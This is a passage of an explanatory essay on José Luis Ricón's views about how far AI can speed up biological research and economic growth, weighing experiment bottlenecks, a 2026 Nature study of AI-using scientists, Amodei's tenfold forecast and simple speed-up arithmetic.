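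Another interviewee worried that researchers who let a model choose three or five alloys to make, instead of testing 100,000, might find a good alloy sooner but overlook a better one. They would also produce fewer measurements for training the next model, which could make the shortage of data worse later.

### Institutions and the time people spend coordinating

Ricón wrote less in these essays about how institutions affect the pace. In 2023 he quoted at length from AlQuraishi's post written after the first version of AlphaFold won a 2018 contest in predicting protein structures. Dozens of university groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers between them, had worked on the problem for decades. About ten people at DeepMind, most of them experts in machine learning, beat all of these groups. AlQuraishi called this a serious indictment of academic science.

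AlQuraishi was even harsher about drug companies. Protein folding mattered much more to Novartis and Pfizer than to Google's parent company, Alphabet, yet they let a newcomer win. He called their basic research groups "laughable" and attributed this to the companies' narrow focus on research into particular targets.

Ricón presents the post as the best summary of how specialists reacted. He often writes about how science is organised, but he doesn't argue in either his 2022 essay on AI or his 2023 essay on biology that reforming universities or companies would speed up AI-driven science. That is a reasonable inference from what he quotes, but he gives much less support for it than for the limits on experiments and data.

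DeepMind's success also suggests that a small team can sometimes get around slow institutions. But DeepMind had a well-defined problem, a regular contest to measure progress and a public archive of known structures. Experimental biologists, many of them at universities, had spent decades filling that archive, so the institutions AlQuraishi criticised had produced the data that let DeepMind beat them. Outsiders would find it much harder to do the same for a disease on which nobody has collected the right data.

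In the 2022 essay, Ricón says that large companies like Google are less efficient than they could be because they lose time to coordination. No employee can be an engineer, a lawyer and an accountant at once, or remember all the company's code. People can't share their thoughts directly, so they hold meetings. As the company grows, it needs managers and then managers of managers, and it has to keep replacing people who leave.

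He then suggests that an advanced AI system might be like a Google whose employees communicate telepathically, remember as much as they like and think 100 times faster. He was writing about whether such a system could threaten humanity, but much of the reasoning also applies to laboratory research. A group of AI systems with the same goals could plan a study of aging without weeks of meetings, but they would still have to wait for the mice to grow old.

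A group can also lose time for reasons unrelated to how well its members communicate. Tim Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, criticises companies, funders and policymakers for treating AI as a "magic accelerant". He borrows a comparison with adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay, and asks why the tollbooth is there. An ethics review or a safety trial may be slow for a good reason, while other procedures may be slow only because nobody has changed them. AI could help with the paperwork in either case, but people would still have to decide which steps to keep.

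The largest study of how AI has affected scientists' work suggests that AI helps individual scientists more clearly than it helps science as a whole. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Hao, Xu and colleagues, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Early-career scientists who used AI took 7.3 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

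AI papers also had 1.33 fewer authors on average, mainly because they had fewer junior scientists. This fits Ricón's expectation that AI could reduce the need for large teams, though it doesn't show that the smaller teams spent less time coordinating. Ambitious people may be more likely to take up a new method, which could explain some of the difference in output, even though Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers. Scientists who publish three times as many papers also don't necessarily make three times as many discoveries.

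Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects are close together. They compared how widely samples of AI papers and other papers were spread out. The AI papers' range was 4.63% narrower overall, and it was narrower in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers were also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists in later work.

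The 4.63% difference between the two sets of papers is small. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so AI can't have narrowed science as a whole by nearly that much. Most of the period studied also came before large language models, although early results for newer systems pointed the same way.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel and receive more citations, though the benefits depend heavily on how researchers use AI. The two findings are compatible because a paper can combine ideas in a new way and still be about a popular subject. If many researchers write papers like this, individual papers will be more original but the field as a whole will cover less ground.

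Hao and colleagues also examined why scientists used AI more on some topics than others. Funding priorities had almost no relation to this, but data availability appeared to matter a great deal. This complicates Ricón's plan, which needs large amounts of data on perturbations that nobody has tried. A scientist can publish sooner by applying AI to an existing dataset than by spending years producing a new one, even if the new dataset would be more useful to everyone else.

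## What his view implies for forecasts of research and growth

Neither of Ricón's main essays on AI and biology gives a date for faster medical progress or a figure for economic growth. But he has taken positions on several questions that such forecasts depend on, and with a few added assumptions, those positions imply rough numbers.

### What Ricón has predicted

In his 2022 essay on AI risk on Nintil, Ricón agreed with the researcher Ajeya Cotra that AI models would become able to advance science and technology. He had no good model of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. For the essay, he imagined a system that could do any mental task a living person can do, but 100 times faster and with better planning. He leaned towards gradual progress, in which systems for particular tasks keep improving, but said he hadn't thought about it much. In his 2023 biology essay on Nintil,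 he wrote that he had no concrete timeline for solving biology with machine learning either.

Some people expect much faster progress because of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and each version builds a better one. Ricón left this out of the 2022 essay to avoid losing readers who find it far-fetched. He assumed that a system could improve itself somewhat but would start out close to the best possible design, and argued that speed, memory and planning would be enough to make it powerful. He saw some merit in the sceptics' arguments. One, from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, is that an AI that designs a better chip still has to wait for a factory to make it. But Ricón acknowledged that he hadn't seriously examined the question, so forecasters can't count him as having rejected self-improvement.

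He also doubted that the first human-level AI would quickly provide an enormous workforce. The writer and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky had estimated that the computing power used to train such a system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Ricón replied that Karnofsky had ignored memory. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, and its developers supposedly trained it on 1,024 chips with up to 32 gigabytes each, which is enough memory for only about 90 copies. He was willing to multiply this by 100 for future improvements. His count is probably still too low, because many conversations can share one loaded copy of a model.

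AI is a small part of what Ricón writes about. Nintil's *Categories* page lists 19 posts on ageing, ten on GDP growth and four on AI. His early post *Future challenges for AI* (2016) ranks four problems by difficulty, without giving dates: card games such as Hearthstone, the video game StarCraft, automated engineering, and entrepreneurship. He thought it close to implausible that the machine learning of the time could master StarCraft from large amounts of data, and said something new would probably be necessary. An AI mastered the game three years later.

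In *Images and Words*, a November 2022 essay on Nintil, Ricón forecast what AI would be able to do by 2026. He predicted that image generators would reliably produce well-ordered text by then, because one of Google's models could already do it sometimes. But he did not expect AI to make a Hollywood-quality film without human help. A two-hour film has more than 172,000 frames, so for a 90% chance that all of them are right, each frame has to be right with a probability above 0.999999. He admitted that this calculation treats the frames as independent, which they aren't, and that film-makers could tolerate a few bad frames or try again.

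Neither forecast is about science, but the second rests on a type of argument that people also make about research, that a long task is likely to fail because each of its many steps carries a small chance of error. The argument is weaker when a system can find and correct its mistakes. This is much easier in mathematics, where a computer can check every step, than in medicine, where a mistake may show up only in a trial.

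### A project with four years of thinking and six of experiments

Ricón doesn't calculate how much faster research would become if AI sped up the thinking but not the experiments. The calculation is simple, though, and the following numbers are invented to illustrate it. Suppose a project takes ten years. Researchers spend four of them reading, planning and analysing data, and six waiting for experiments. Then:

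new length = (4 ÷ speed-up in thinking) + (6 × share of experiment time still needed)

An AI that thinks 100 times faster, as in Ricón's essay, finishes four years of thinking in about two weeks. If the experiments still take six years, the whole project takes 6.04 years.

| Speed of thinking | Experiment time still needed | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | All | 6.04 years | 1.7 times |
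| 1 million times | All | 6.00 years | 1.7 times |
| 100 times | Half | 3.04 years | 3.3 times |
| 100 times | One tenth | 0.64 years | 16 times |

Making the AI another 10,000 times faster saves only about two more weeks. So beyond a certain point, the speed at which AI can think matters little for research of this kind, though much of the debate about self-improvement is about that speed. It matters much more whether a better AI needs fewer or shorter experiments.

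Forecasts that leave out the experiments can therefore be far too high. In Codon's *AI for Science* (2023), Alexander Titus and Niko McCarty imagine an AI scientist that at first makes discoveries as fast as a person and then improves by 10% a year. After 20 years, it would make them about seven times as fast. If only the thinking improved at that rate, the invented project would still take 6.6 years by then, or go 1.5 times as fast. Titus and McCarty thought a more modest outcome was more realistic, in which models suggest follow-up experiments and people decide which to run.

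The answer also depends heavily on how the project's time was initially split between thinking and experiments. If thinking took nine of the ten years, an AI that thought 100 times faster would finish the project in 1.09 years without cutting any experiments. Researchers in different fields would give very different splits, and the time they spend waiting for colleagues, money or permission isn't clearly thinking or experimentation.

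The calculation also covers only the time that one project takes. A country with ten times as many laboratories could run ten times as many projects at once, and would get more new treatments a year even if each took as long as before. Ricón suggests that an AI could lease equipment and hire people, which might allow this kind of expansion. But every extra laboratory costs money, and having more of them doesn't help when one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next.

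Ricón's own plan for biology would at first require more experiments, because a model that chooses treatments directly needs a lot of data on perturbations, and tests of existing models suggest that researchers don't have enough of the right kind. The model would reduce the number of experiments needed only later, if its choices are good. The plan therefore implies a period of heavy spending on data with few new treatments, and perhaps much faster progress afterwards. Ricón doesn't estimate how long the first period would last.

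### Amodei's tenfold speed-up

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts similar limits but is much more optimistic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he lists the slowness of the physical world, missing data and human rules among the things that limit intelligence. He still expects powerful AI, once it exists, to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

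This is a tenfold speed-up. To match it, the hypothetical project would have to finish in one year, so the experiments would have to shrink from six years to just under one, a cut of 84%. Amodei has two main reasons to think something like this is possible. First, he believes much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, that make many later experiments easier. Large numbers of brilliant AI scientists could make such discoveries more often. Second, he thinks trials take so long partly because companies have to test drugs that barely work.

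Ricón would probably accept at least part of the first reason, because he is hopeful about the falling cost of reading DNA and testing genetic changes. The second reason has some basis in statistics. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. The company can finish recruiting sooner and may be able to stop the trial early.

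However, neither reason helps much when the process under study is slow. Ageing, the subject Ricón knows best, may be the hardest case. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, and researchers testing whether a drug extends its life have to wait, unless they find an early measurement that reliably predicts lifespan. To show that the measurement is reliable, they first have to follow animals until they die. Amodei's figure could be right for some infections or cancers and far too high for ageing.

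Both men agree that experiments limit progress. Amodei predicts a large saving, while Ricón accepts that an AI would have to run experiments but doesn't estimate how many. Ricón's premises are compatible with a speed-up by a factor of 1.7 or of ten. Amodei has a commercial interest in optimism about AI, as Ricón has in optimism about biotechnology.

### From faster research to economic growth

Suppose research now raises output per person by 1% a year, and faster research raises this figure in proportion. After 20 years at today's pace, output per person would be 22% higher. With research 1.7 times as fast, it would be about 39% higher, and with research 3.3 times as fast, about 91% higher. With research ten times as fast, it would be nearly seven times today's level.

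These figures are generous for several reasons. New discoveries may become harder to find. A drug affects the economy only after regulators approve it and doctors prescribe it. Even then, an extra year of healthy retirement adds little to measured output. Biology is only one of the fields that growth depends on, and others may speed up by very different amounts.

Growth models with bottlenecks add a further reason. In a simple one, half of all costs go on work that AI can do and half on work that it can't, and people need both in fixed proportions. If AI makes the first half ten times as productive, total costs fall to 0.05 + 0.5, or 55% of what they were, and the economy can produce 1.8 times as much. Even if the first half became free, output could only double. This is the same arithmetic as in the ten-year project. Output can grow more if people can replace some of the work that AI can't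 do with work that it can, so economists who build such models have to estimate how easily people can do this. For research, this means estimating how far thinking can replace experiments.

Entrepreneurship may be another bottleneck. Ricón put it last in his 2016 list because he thought it the hardest problem for AI. His examples were noticing that a neighbourhood could support a bakery, or that it would be profitable to make electric cars in a certain place with parts from certain suppliers. The data is noisy, much of it is missing, and there is little time to decide. A discovery adds to growth only when somebody turns it into a product that people want, so an AI that was excellent at science but poor at entrepreneurship would have a smaller effect on the economy than one that was good at both.

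### Mathematics needs no laboratory

If Ricón is right that experiments slow AI down, AI should make the fastest progress in fields that don't need them. Mathematics in 2026 fits this prediction. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog that makes and scores forecasts about AI, describes a flurry of news about AI proving dozens of esoteric theorems. Proving a theorem doesn't require waiting for a cell to grow or a patient to recover, and mathematicians can check a proof by going through its steps, sometimes with a computer's help.

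These proofs make one of Ricón's doubts outdated. In the November 2022 essay, he wrote that language models would find it hard to produce anything new because they were trained to predict the most likely next word. He expected them to help beginners reach the level of experts soon, but he distinguished this from going beyond what experts know. In 2023 he still found the models too conservative to tell people new things. He underestimated how far other kinds of training could take them, especially on problems where a computer can check the answers.

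But the proofs give little reason to drop his point about experiments, because mathematics is almost all thinking. A model that thinks 100 times faster can do the work nearly 100 times faster. Ricón had looked forward to models that could produce special relativity or CRISPR without having read about either. Special relativity is closer to a mathematical proof than CRISPR is, because Einstein worked mainly from results that physicists already had. An AI might have proposed CRISPR editing from earlier papers on bacteria, but someone would still have had to show in a laboratory that it worked.

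### Can AI save experiments?

In 2016 the evidence suggested that AI would need many more trials than people do to learn. Ricón pointed out on Nintil that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had needed hundreds of millions of games to become really good, while the champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000. In the Atari game Frostbite, an AI needed about 462 hours to reach 80% of the human level, and people did better than that after two hours. This made little difference in games, which computers can play very quickly, but a method that needed thousands of times as many experiments as a good scientist would be useless in biology.

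An AI that chose its experiments well would need fewer of them. *TastyBench* makes this argument about AI research. It treats "research taste" as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same resources. The same reasoning should apply to mice and laboratory time.

If good taste let an AI learn twice as much from each experiment, the hypothetical project's six years of experiments would shrink to three, and the whole project would be 3.3 times as fast.

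There are good reasons to expect a smaller gain. A drug company must run the trials that regulators require, while an AI researcher can skip an experiment whenever another looks more useful. If three of the six years were spent on compulsory trials, halving the other three would give a speed-up of only 2.2. Even an AI that needed no other experiments would give a speed-up of at most 3.3. Experiments on computers also return clear results quickly, so a model can learn from one before it chooses the next, whereas a biologist may wait months for a result and then find that the cells were contaminated.

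When results take this long, it is more important to choose the right research at the start, and AI models have struggled to do so. Anthropic tested them with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for research on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 helped to write the proposals, and experienced researchers judged which in each pair was better. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these judgements 77% of the time, while the best model agreed 60% of the time. That score is barely distinguishable from guessing, because with only 92 pairs, random guesses would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20.

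The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the human judges discussed the proposals and adjusted their ratings, which the models could not do. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would have succeeded. Drug discovery differs from AI safety, but a company choosing a drug target also has to commit to years of work based on a proposal.

### How far to trust his caution

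In a 2022 essay on Nintil, Ricón cited a report by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that machine learning was progressing faster than expected, and added that the average person would probably be even more surprised.

Progress has since surprised people who follow it closely. In mid-January, the forecaster who writes Planned Obsolescence predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete in 2026 with a 50% success rate, measured by the time the task takes people. By early March, that prediction already seemed too cautious. She later decided that AI had also disproved her prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but on closer inspection she found the case more ambiguous.

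Ricón made the same kind of mistake about StarCraft and about whether language models could say anything new. His instinct is to look for the part of a problem that has not improved and expect it to keep holding back the rest. In his Nintil essay about 2026, he contrasted this with extrapolating from past progress. Extrapolating would have worked better in these cases, so readers should probably discount his caution about what AI models can do.

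These mistakes are much weaker evidence about medicine, because they concerned games, text, software and mathematics. A forecaster could have been right about every benchmark and still expected drugs to arrive far too soon. But the number of experiments an AI can save depends partly on what models can do, so forecasters may have underestimated that too. This is a reason to estimate a larger saving than a cautious reader of Ricón would have in 2023.
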